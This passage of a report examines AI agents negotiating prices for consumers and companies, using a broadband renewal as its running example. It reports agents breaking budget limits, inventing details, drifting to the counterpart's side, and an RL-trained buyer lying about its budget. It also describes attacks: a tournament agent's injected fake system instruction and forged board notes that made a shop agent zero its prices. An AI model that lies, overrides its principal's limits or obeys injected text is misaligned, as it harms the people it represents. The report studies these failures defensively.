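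- *c* and *v* are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its own range, with a positive probability density throughout;
- the two ranges overlap in more than a single point, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile;
- each side wants to maximise its expected gain in money.

A trading procedure takes a report from each side, then determines the probability of a trade and the payments. Under those assumptions, no procedure has all four of these properties:

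1. **Efficiency:** the trade always happens if *v* > *c* and never happens if *v* < *c*.
2. **Incentive compatibility:** each side does best on average by reporting its true figure, provided the other does too.
3. **Individual rationality:** neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its figure is.
4. **Budget balance:** the seller never receives more than the buyer pays.

The result covers free-form haggling as well as procedures with formal reports. If both sides have a best way to haggle, a program could ask each side for its true limit, haggle that way for them, and reach the same outcome. Economists call this the revelation principle.

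The theorem doesn't apply when both sides know a deal is worthwhile. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' games, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would always suit both. A broadband provider can rarely be that certain, because some customers would rather leave than pay $50.

### A program that sees both limits

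Since each side wants to hide its price limit from the other, both could send their limits to a neutral program. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a working demonstration. The buyer's side records what it wants and its maximum price, and can't change the record afterwards. Ordinary software on the seller's side submits the minimum price in a sealed bid. The language models can search for products and discuss them, but they don't choose these numbers. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, the program reports that no agreement is possible. Otherwise it sets a price, which the buyer still has to approve.

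The program chooses the price that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The mathematician John Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: no available gain is wasted, the two sides are treated alike, the result is the same whatever units the gains are measured in, and the result stays the same if options the rule would not have chosen are removed.

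For the broadband renewal, the program maximises (65 − *p*)(*p* − 50). The two gains add up to $15, so if one is 7.50 + *x*, the other is 7.50 − *x*. Their product is 56.25 − *x*², which is largest when *x* is zero. Each side therefore gains $7.50, and the price is $57.50. For any ceiling *B* and floor *S*, the same reasoning gives the midpoint, (*B* + *S*) ÷ 2. Cognizant adds that if the ceiling is above the seller's list price, the program uses the list price instead.

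The calculation is fair only if the limits are true, and both sides have a reason to misreport them. Suppose the customer thinks the provider's floor is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $70, and the provider reports it honestly. If she reports a ceiling of *r*, she gets a deal whenever the floor is below *r*. Her expected monthly gain is [25(*r* − 40) − ¾(*r* − 40)²] ÷ 30, which is highest when *r* is about $56.67. She gains $6.94 on average by reporting that figure, compared with $5.21 if she reports her true ceiling of $65, even though her chance of a deal falls from 83% to 56%.

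The provider can gain in the same way by overstating its floor. If the customer reports $55 and the provider $60, the program finds no agreement, although their true limits left $15 a month to share. Cognizant acknowledges that its method doesn't guarantee honest reports, and under the theorem, any method that did would have to give up something else.

Once the program announces the price, each side can also work out the other's limit. The provider knows that its floor was $50 and the midpoint was $57.50, so the customer must have reported 2 × 57.50 − 50, or $65. It can use that figure when she renews next year. A customer's agent could also find the floor without making a deal, by trying $40, then $45, then $50. In Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), a demonstration with a fictional hotel, the program restricts repeated attempts for the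 same booking. An agent might still learn something by asking about the following night. For broadband, the program could allow one attempt per renewal.

Splitting the surplus equally may also seem unfair. A customer who depends on her connection and would pay up to $75 is charged $62.50, while another customer pays $57.50 for the same service. The formula also covers only price, so it would need a separate calculation for each contract length and exit fee.

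A language model could weigh more terms than a formula could. In another experiment, Erdogan and colleagues instructed a third copy of the model to propose trades to the two agents that would maximise their total gain. It came close to the maximum when it knew both sides' exact values, while agents that negotiated directly did better with coarse information. The experimenters supplied the true values, but a real mediator would have to rely on what each side chose to report.

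### Who would run the intermediary

Whoever operates the program could see the most that each customer would pay. Few customers would report that figure honestly to a program run by their broadband provider. The maker of the customer's agent may not be neutral either, since Meta plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions that Muse brings them. Cognizant expects that independent companies trusted by both sides will run such programs, but warns that these companies could become bottlenecks for commerce and regulation.

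The operator's fee should not favour either side. A percentage of the price would reward the operator for higher prices, and a fee for each completed deal would reward it for pushing people into agreements. A small flat fee for each attempt, split equally, would avoid both problems.

Cognizant has published its code, which lets outsiders check the formula but doesn't prove that an operator runs the same code. To check this, each side could send an auditor a hash of its limit combined with a random number before the calculation. The auditor could later ask for the limits in a sample of cases, check them against the hashes and recalculate the prices. This would expose an operator that shifted prices in the company's favour or let the company change its floor after seeing the customer's ceiling. A regulator could also submit test cases.

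An audit of prices would not reveal whether the operator had copied and sold the ceilings. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, could prevent this by letting the two sides' computers calculate the midpoint together without showing either limit to anyone. The customer would no longer have to trust an operator with her $65 limit, but the provider could still work out that limit from the price.

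## Bargaining: what agents get for the people they represent

Few negotiations will have a neutral program to set the price, so most customers will depend on how well their own agents haggle. Early results were encouraging. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), language models haggled with little guidance and usually agreed on a price close to what economic theory predicts. Researchers have since studied which side does better, and why.

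### Project Deal

The best evidence from trade in real goods comes from Project Deal, a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of Anthropic's San Francisco staff on their behalf. Anthropic ran the market, and each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend. The agents traded on Slack, an office messaging service, where software gave them turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

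Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People handed over their goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, and the other three markets were simulated. Agents in the real market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. The four markets together produced 782 deals.

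The same items came up for sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare what each model got for them. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. These differences are 12% to 13% of the average price, $20.05. They are a fifth or more of the median price, $12, but the average is a fairer comparison because the differences are also averages. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals each.

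Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The difference in asking prices accounts for $20 of the $30 gap between the final prices. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic also reports that items sold for $24.18 on average when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the extra $2.45 that a weaker buyer paid for the same item. The $2.45 figure is the better guide because the two averages come from different sets of deals.

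The people who did worse didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. The average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction differed by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets without telling them which models had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. With so few people, that split is consistent with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus.

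These people could at least compare four outcomes, whereas the broadband customer will see only one.

The experiment has several limits. The participants were volunteers who worked together and were spending Anthropic's money, and one asked his agent to be nice because the others were his coworkers. No company was trying to make a profit. Both models came from the same developer, so the experiment compared a large Claude with a small one, and the gap between rival products may differ. The price comparison covers only items that sold, and Anthropic warns that it may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

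Some agents also made things up. One apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. This did no harm in a conversation about borrowing a dog for the day, but an invented detail about a bike's condition could have cost the buyer money.

### Tough talk and patience

Project Deal and Project Swap both suggested that telling an agent to be aggressive makes little difference. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, seems to contradict this. The patience that the prompt asked for had by far the most influence on how the two sides split the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation that the analysis could explain.

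Both findings can be true, because telling an agent to "negotiate hard" may do little more than change the wording of its messages, whereas patience affects whether it accepts $62 or makes another counteroffer. The broadband customer would therefore probably gain more by telling her agent not to accept anything above $60 until the provider has refused three times to go lower. Anthropic also considers the question open, and cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompts did affect their agents' results.

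### Four ways to lose money

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already run a larger and more controlled test in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They collected the list prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and used a model to estimate what each one cost the seller. Nine models then negotiated over 50 of these products, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller's agent knew the product's cost, the buyer's agent knew its budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree.

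The researchers gave the buyer one of five budgets. For a broadband renewal with a list price of $80 and a cost of $50, these would be $96, $80, $65, $50 and $40. No acceptable deal exists at the lowest budget, so a good agent should refuse.

**Broken limits.** Some agents bought above their budget or sold below cost, although their prompts prohibited it. The table gives the rates for seven of the nine models across all budgets.

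| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers with the smallest budgets were most at risk of overspending. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded a high budget but exceeded a middling one in 18.7% of cases and a low one in 20.2%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer with $500 for a $1,000 iPhone. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone. It won a discount, as instructed, but spent $400 more than the buyer wanted. A spending limit enforced in code would have blocked the purchase.

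Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price, mostly when they had the highest budget. This often began when the seller's agent asked how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent revealed its budget, although its prompt told it not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent then quoted a price close to that figure. A broadband customer willing to pay $96 could pay $90 for a service that the provider's website offers at $80. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay. Any agent can avoid overpaying by looking up the public price first.

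**Deadlock.** Zhu and colleagues define a deadlock as a negotiation that uses up all 30 rounds without an agreement or a refusal. Weaker buyers on low budgets were the most prone to it, especially Qwen2.5-7B. They kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. One or two more offers would have been sensible, since a seller can lie about its minimum, but these agents had no stopping point. Software could end the conversation once the other side has repeated a price three times. Without such a rule, both sides pay for the computing, and the customer's contract may renew at $80 before the negotiation ends.

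Agents with more to spend bargained less. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. Part of this difference may arise because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within their budget.

The broadband customer's longer mandate has this weakness because it tells her agent to accept $60 or less. An agent could read that as permission to stop at $60 when the provider would have accepted $55. A better instruction would say that $60 is acceptable only as a final offer.

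These were models from 2025 and earlier, and today's strongest models keep to their budgets more reliably. In a 2026 test described below, GPT-5.4 never went over its budget when it reasoned at length before answering. But *AgenticPay* (2026), a set of tests ranging from one buyer and one seller to markets with many of each, still found substantial gaps in bargaining skill between leading models.

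### Why the seller's model mattered more

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the average discount depended much more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

The list price probably explains much of this difference. Bargaining starts there, and only the seller can lower it. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the average discount was 6.1%, so even a buyer that paid the list price would have lost only that much. A weak seller can be talked down to its cost. As the seller, GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1 an average discount of 17.4%.

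Buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid 1% to 2% more than when the agents were evenly matched, and sellers whose agent was weaker than the buyer's took in 7% to 14% less. The second figure is a loss of revenue, though Stanford HAI calls it a loss of profit, because it is calculated from what buyers paid. The percentage loss of profit is larger because the seller's costs stay the same. A 14% cut from $57.50 would leave the broadband provider with $49.45, which is below its $50 floor.

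A company can also choose the wrong agent if it looks at only one measure. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but lost many sales. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed more deals but at thin margins, so a provider that judged its agent by the number of renewals would have picked one of the least profitable. GPT-4.1 did best overall, with 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5.

### Agents that drift to the other side

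An agent can stay within every limit and still stop representing its principal. In Salesforce's invented shoe return, the customer's agent ends up suggesting a higher fee. The example exaggerates a kind of over-accommodation that the company's researchers have measured in other transactions. For *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent dealing in hotel rooms, cars or business supplies. Another model then read each conversation and judged whether either agent had begun to talk or decide as if it belonged to the other side. Its judgments agreed with human reviewers' in 91% of a sample.

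In one conversation, a customer's agent drifted into the seller's role and began offering packages to the hotel it was supposed to be booking, and the hotel's agent accepted one. Drift occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o drifted in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted in at least 64% of conversations, whatever it was buying, and GPT-5 in at most 10%. Customers' agents drifted more often than sellers' agents. The researchers suggest this is because models are trained on more text written from a company's side.

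The drift typically began around the seventh or eighth turn. The broadband renewal, with six offers, might be over by then, but a dispute over a charge could easily last longer.

Counting completed deals misses the problem, because 93% of all the conversations ended in a deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues counted how often agents drifted, but an agent that briefly talks like a hotel manager may still get a reasonable room rate, so the average cost to the customer is unclear.

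Reasoning before each message hardly helped. Models that reasoned drifted in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and the amount of reasoning made no difference. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue helped some models a little. The most effective remedy was making the agent fill in a field stating its role before each message, which cut the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested. Any developer could easily adopt this, but 9% is still a high rate for an agent that spends people's money.

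### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator that pays close attention to the other side can use what it learns. Suppose the provider's agent works out that the customer cares most about being able to leave without a fee. It could offer to drop the fee in return for another $2 or $3 a month, which might leave both sides better off, whereas an accommodating agent would drop the fee without asking for anything in return.

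Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested which of these agents do. A buyer and a seller, both running on the open model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, such as the price, warranty, colour and delivery date. The researchers gave each side private priorities, and in some runs gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best it could get).

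| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained. The seller's result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, a drop small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped it. In their written reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. The seller's agent then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different models or interiors and the seller gave way, the final price was no higher than when the buyer gave way.

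Sellers' agents were softer in this experiment, while customers' agents drifted more in the hotel and car conversations. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so neither a customer nor a company can assume its agent will be tougher.

The researchers tried to fix this by making each agent name, before every offer, one thing it would give up and one thing it wanted in return. The offers became tidier, but among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Each exchange made sense by itself, but the agents didn't build on it in the next round.

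The first price that either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price did. The ruby in Project Deal followed the same pattern, and so did the folding bike. Opus offered the bike at $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they agreed on $65, the midpoint.

Splitting the difference rewards whoever opens further from a reasonable price. If the broadband agents met halfway between the provider's $80 and the customer's $48, she would pay $64 and keep $1 of the $15 surplus. If her agent had opened at $40, she would have paid $60. An agent with no better strategy should therefore open low, but not so low that the provider's agent ends the conversation. Basing its offers on the rival's price helps to hide the customer's limit and makes the provider's list price matter less.

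### Training a model to bargain

Developers train most models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Reinforcement learning can also train a model for other goals. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Software can easily score a negotiation by its final price.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, a medium-sized open model, to buy household products from a seller running on the same model. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's score is

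(*B* − *P*) ÷ |*B* − *C*|

In the broadband renewal, *B* is $65 and *C* is $50, so a price of $57.50 scores 0.5 and $52 scores 0.87. Ending without a deal scores 0. If the customer's ceiling were $45, a deal at $50 would score −1, so the agent would learn to walk away. An agent that offers more than its budget also scores −1, and the negotiation ends.

Over the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with lower offers. By round 20 its offers were so low that sellers often refused, and it closed fewer deals than at any other point. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and sellers began to engage again. From round 30 it went back to opening low but kept sellers talking for longer, and about 90% of the negotiations that could produce a deal did so.

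On products it hadn't seen, the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed, up from 24% before training. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, took 44%. Both closed about 92% of possible deals. Training also cut the share of negotiations with over-budget offers from 10.4% to 0.1%.

Some of this advantage depended on facing a familiar seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's average score fell to 0.41, still more than twice GPT-5.4's score of 0.18 as a buyer. With $15 a month at stake, those scores would be worth $6.12 and $2.73 to the broadband customer. But the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals and GPT-5.4 closed 91%, so a customer who dreads switching provider might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4. Sellers could also defend against the trained buyer by refusing nearly everything. A seller instructed to do this held the buyer's score to 0.12.

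One of the researchers' examples shows that the model also learned to lie about its budget. With $56 to spend on a beauty product, the untrained model opened at $50 and then offered all $56. The trained model opened at $10, moved up to $25, and then offered $30 with the words "I can go no higher." It got the product for $30, with another $26 still available. Nothing in the scoring discouraged the false statement. Developers could fix this particular lie fairly easily, because the training software has access to the true budget and could subtract points for false statements about it.

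Training can also improve a seller's agent. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller agent one item, three interested buyers and seven messages to divide among them. Models without this training tended to fix on an early bid. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers but sold to the one with the highest budget only 38% of the time, hardly better than choosing at random. A trained Qwen3-30B seller sold to that buyer in more than 99% of its deals. It earned 70% of the gap between its cost and the list price, compared with 18% for GPT-5.1.

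In one case, an item cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller talked to only one buyer and sold it for $19. The trained seller quoted the list price to all three buyers, noticed which one kept raising its offer, and sold to that buyer for $32.50.

The trained seller's lead shrank in a market with five less predictable buyers, where it scored 0.54 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.40. It closed 71% of its deals, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. A broadband provider doesn't have to choose between customers because it can serve them all, but it could use the same skill to find out who would pay more.

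### Who gains

One reason for optimism is that agents could bargain for people who now don't bargain at all. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents will sharply reduce transaction costs, the time and money people spend on finding, negotiating and enforcing deals. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who used these costs to explain why firms exist. Hiring someone to negotiate can be worthwhile for a house sale, but not for a $60 broadband bill. An agent makes the smaller negotiation worthwhile too, and Shahidi and colleagues suggest it could give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor".

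On this view, most of the benefit comes from having an agent at all, even a mediocre one. If a customer would otherwise let her contract renew at $80 a month, a mediocre agent that gets her $62 saves her $216 a year. That is four-fifths of the $270 she would save with a better agent that gets her $57.50.

That calculation assumes the provider changes nothing in response. Today, customers who pay the list price help fund discounts for those who complain. If most customers sent agents, the provider would lose much of that income and might raise the list price or cut the discounts. People without an agent would then pay the most. Shahidi and colleagues warn that something similar has happened in hiring, where applying has become so easy that many firms receive several times as many applications as before. Each applicant is acting sensibly, but together they make the market more congested.

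On a pessimistic reading, the better deals will go to whoever can pay for the better model. How much this matters depends on which experiment is the better guide. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyer agents running weaker models paid up to 2% more, which is about $14 a year on a $57.50 monthly bill. Haiku buyers in Project Deal paid about 12% more, or about $84 a year on the same bill. Even at the higher figure, a customer would need about three such bills to justify a $20 monthly agent subscription, which costs $240 a year. On a $30,000 car, the same percentages come to between $600 and $3,600, so a better agent is worth most to people who already spend the most.

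The gap between customers and companies may be larger than the gap between one customer and another. A provider with 100,000 renewals earns an extra $1.2 million a year for each dollar its agent adds to the monthly price, so it can afford the strongest model or train its own. It can also find out which of two models is better by trying both on thousands of customers and comparing the average prices. A customer who renews once a year can't run that test.

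However, bargaining skill may not stay expensive. The buyer that beat GPT-5.4 was a medium-sized model that anyone can download, and a consumer organisation could train one and give it away. Companies would respond by training their sellers, and that could work. Buyers from the earlier training programme had taken 84% of the surplus from an untrained seller, but the trained seller kept most of the margin against buyers from the same programme. The comparison is loose because the trained seller had three buyers to choose from, but a customer's agent may well start losing to newer sellers within a year, even if it was excellent before.

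People would normally leave an agent that got them worse deals, but only if they could tell. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used, and on average they rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger model's. A developer selling to such customers has more reason to make its agent pleasant to use than good at negotiating.

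## Resisting manipulation and injected instructions

A counterpart can change the offers through skilled bargaining, but it can also manipulate the other agent by pressuring it or by getting it to follow instructions that its principal never gave.

Hard bargaining is legitimate. If the provider's agent refuses to go below $70 and threatens to close the chat, the customer's agent can reply with the rival's price or leave. But psychological pressure gives an agent a reason to agree that has little to do with whether the deal is good. The provider's agent might write that its offer expires in ten minutes, or that a senior manager personally approved it. The customer's agent might plead that the customer has had a dreadful month and nobody else will help her. Such statements can pressure an agent even when they are true.

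A prompt injection can work without persuasion by disguising text as a legitimate instruction. For example, a paragraph in the provider's message might look like a notice from the customer's own software asking for the highest price she would pay, and her agent supplies the figure as though she had asked for it. A jailbreak targets the rules that a developer or operator has set. For instance, a provider might forbid its agent to recommend competitors, but the customer's agent gets it to name the cheapest local rival by putting the question inside a bedtime story.

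One message can combine several manipulation tactics, such as an injected instruction presented as coming from a manager. A model that resists one tactic may still be vulnerable to another.

### Why a counterpart's words can work as instructions

A language model receives everything as one long sequence of text. The software marks which parts are the system prompt, which came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train the model to give the system prompt more weight. But this weighting is only a learned tendency, and the right wording can sometimes overcome it. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has only one input for both.

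OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, in which text from a third party redirects the agent. Both can occur in the broadband renewal. The provider's chat software normally treats whoever writes in as the user, the person its model has learned to help, so it treats the customer's agent that way too. The customer's agent, however, should receive the provider's messages as third-party text.

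A negotiating agent can't ignore every instruction in its counterpart's messages, the way an agent reading a web page for information can in principle. The provider's agent may properly ask for the account number, tell the customer's agent to choose between two plans, or ask it to confirm by Friday. Her agent has to decide which requests she would want it to grant while reading text that its adversary wrote.

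### The MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held an online tournament for negotiating agents. Participants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for an agent, tried it out by bargaining over a used lamp, and submitted a final version. The agents then negotiated with one another over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of more than 180,000 negotiations.

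The researchers recorded whether the agents reached a deal, how much value they created together, how much of it each claimed, and how each rated its experience of the other. GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one researcher rated some of the prompts by hand to check those scores.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and did better on all the main measures. They thanked their counterparts more often, used more positive language and phrased more of their proposals tentatively. Dominant agents earned more for themselves when they reached a deal, but the two sides created less value in total. The researchers found no sign that combining warmth and dominance had any effect beyond what each had separately.

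MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) illustrates the pattern with two entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. It struggled to claim value because other agents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get as much as it could, and it did well on every measure.

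In Anthropic's two marketplaces, whether agents were friendly or aggressive barely affected what they got. The tournament's prompts were probably more extreme, and agents lost a lot when their coldness ended the negotiation. The same could happen to the broadband provider, which gains $12 a month from a renewal at $62 and $14 at $64. It would be worse off with a colder agent that always got $64 but lost more than one in seven of the customers a friendlier agent would have kept at $62.

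The evidence on warmth is correlational, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). For example, a customer who has only one broadband provider available will put up with a rude agent.

Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote down its goals, the importance of each term, the point at which it would walk away and what the other side probably wanted. Its prompt also included safeguards to keep counterparts from seeing these notes. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for counterparts' ratings.

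The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used a prompt injection. It sent counterparts text that resembled a system instruction, and many of them revealed the offers they were prepared to make. Whenever a counterpart then proposed something worse than it had revealed, the agent gently pressed for a better offer by asking a question that the negotiation trainer Chris Voss teaches.

Inject+Voss did not win overall because the tournament's ranking balanced value claimed against counterparts' ratings, and its ratings were in the bottom 4%. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that exploiting a counterpart has serious limits as a strategy, but that conclusion depends partly on how they scored the tournament. A customer who gets her broadband for $50 a month has no reason to care how the provider's model rated the conversation, unless the provider reads the record and closes her account.

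### Tactics that work on agents but not on people

A salesman who received a note asking him to write down his lowest price for the customer would laugh or call his manager. Walsh explains that a person would probably see that the request was inappropriate, whereas developers design language models to follow instructions.

The competition's software also made injection easier. Taivo Pungas, who created Inject+Voss, works for Pactum, whose software negotiates with Walmart's suppliers. He writes in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that the platform turned all negotiation messages into user messages, the type that normally carries requests from the person the model is helping. The model therefore received its opponent's words in the same form as its own user's requests. A developer can fix this by labelling the counterpart's messages as third-party text, though the model may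 still follow instructions in them.

Pungas also noticed that once an agent had disclosed its preferences, it tended to stay consistent with them. A human who accidentally reveals a figure can say he misspoke and hold out for a better deal, but a language model rereads its earlier answer at every turn and usually sticks to it. If the customer's agent discloses her $65 limit, restarting it with a clean record may stop it from confirming the limit again, but the provider's agent still has the figure.

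Other tactics work on people but not on agents. After forty minutes on hold, a person may accept $70 just to get off the phone, and may be too embarrassed to haggle over the last $2. Warmth works on both people and agents, presumably because models learn from human writing in which people respond well to kindness and badly to threats.

### Customers' pressure on a company's agent

Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, shows how a company's agent can fail when customers push it. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius, and staff messaged it on Slack. Anthropic reports that staff talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked Claudius why it offered staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to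 discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The same model refused when staff asked how to make harmful substances. Developers work hard to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a plea for 25% off looks like an ordinary chance to be helpful. A broadband provider therefore shouldn't take a model's good score on jailbreak tests as evidence that it will protect the provider's margins.

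For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a supervisor, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit. The shop began to make money, perhaps in spite of Seymour. Anthropic points out that Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

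Written procedures helped more. Anthropic told Claudius to research costs and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. More forceful prompts also reduced unwise discounts. The pressure for discounts eased partly because staff grew tired of asking.

False claims of authority were harder to stop. While staff were choosing a name for the supervisor, one told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed this without evidence, confused the naming vote with an election, and announced that a human employee was now the chief executive. Anthropic had to step in to restore Seymour.

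Nearly 70 journalists then tested the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to PYMNTS, they twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero. The second time, they showed it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority. The shop finished more than $1,000 in the red.

Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to act like "a friend who just wants to be nice." It had added no special defences, and today's models are stronger. But the forged board notes point to a mistake any company could make, letting an agent learn about changes in its authority from a channel that customers can write to. The broadband provider should send such changes only through the system prompt or its own software. Its agent can then treat any chat message about who is in charge as an unverified claim.

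### Companies' pressure on a customer's agent

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested pressure in the other direction, using a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searched a directory, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. They created one market for Mexican restaurants and another for building contractors, each with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

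The customer gained only if the purchase met every requirement. The gain was then the order's value minus the price paid. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so an order that averaged $20 was worth $40, and a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, the customer lost the full $18.

When the directory gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

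The researchers then had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed false credentials, some invented satisfied customers, and others spread scare stories about competitors. Two other versions of the text contained prompt injections, one more forceful than the other. The researchers counted how many payments, out of a possible three, went to the manipulative business.

| Model | False credentials, popularity and scares | Prompt injection |
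| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the forceful version |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often took all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially for credentials and popularity | Often took all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for credentials and popularity | Often took all payments |

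A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, gave manipulators very little money, but only because it seldom managed to pay anyone. A test of resistance to manipulation should therefore also measure whether the agent can do its job.

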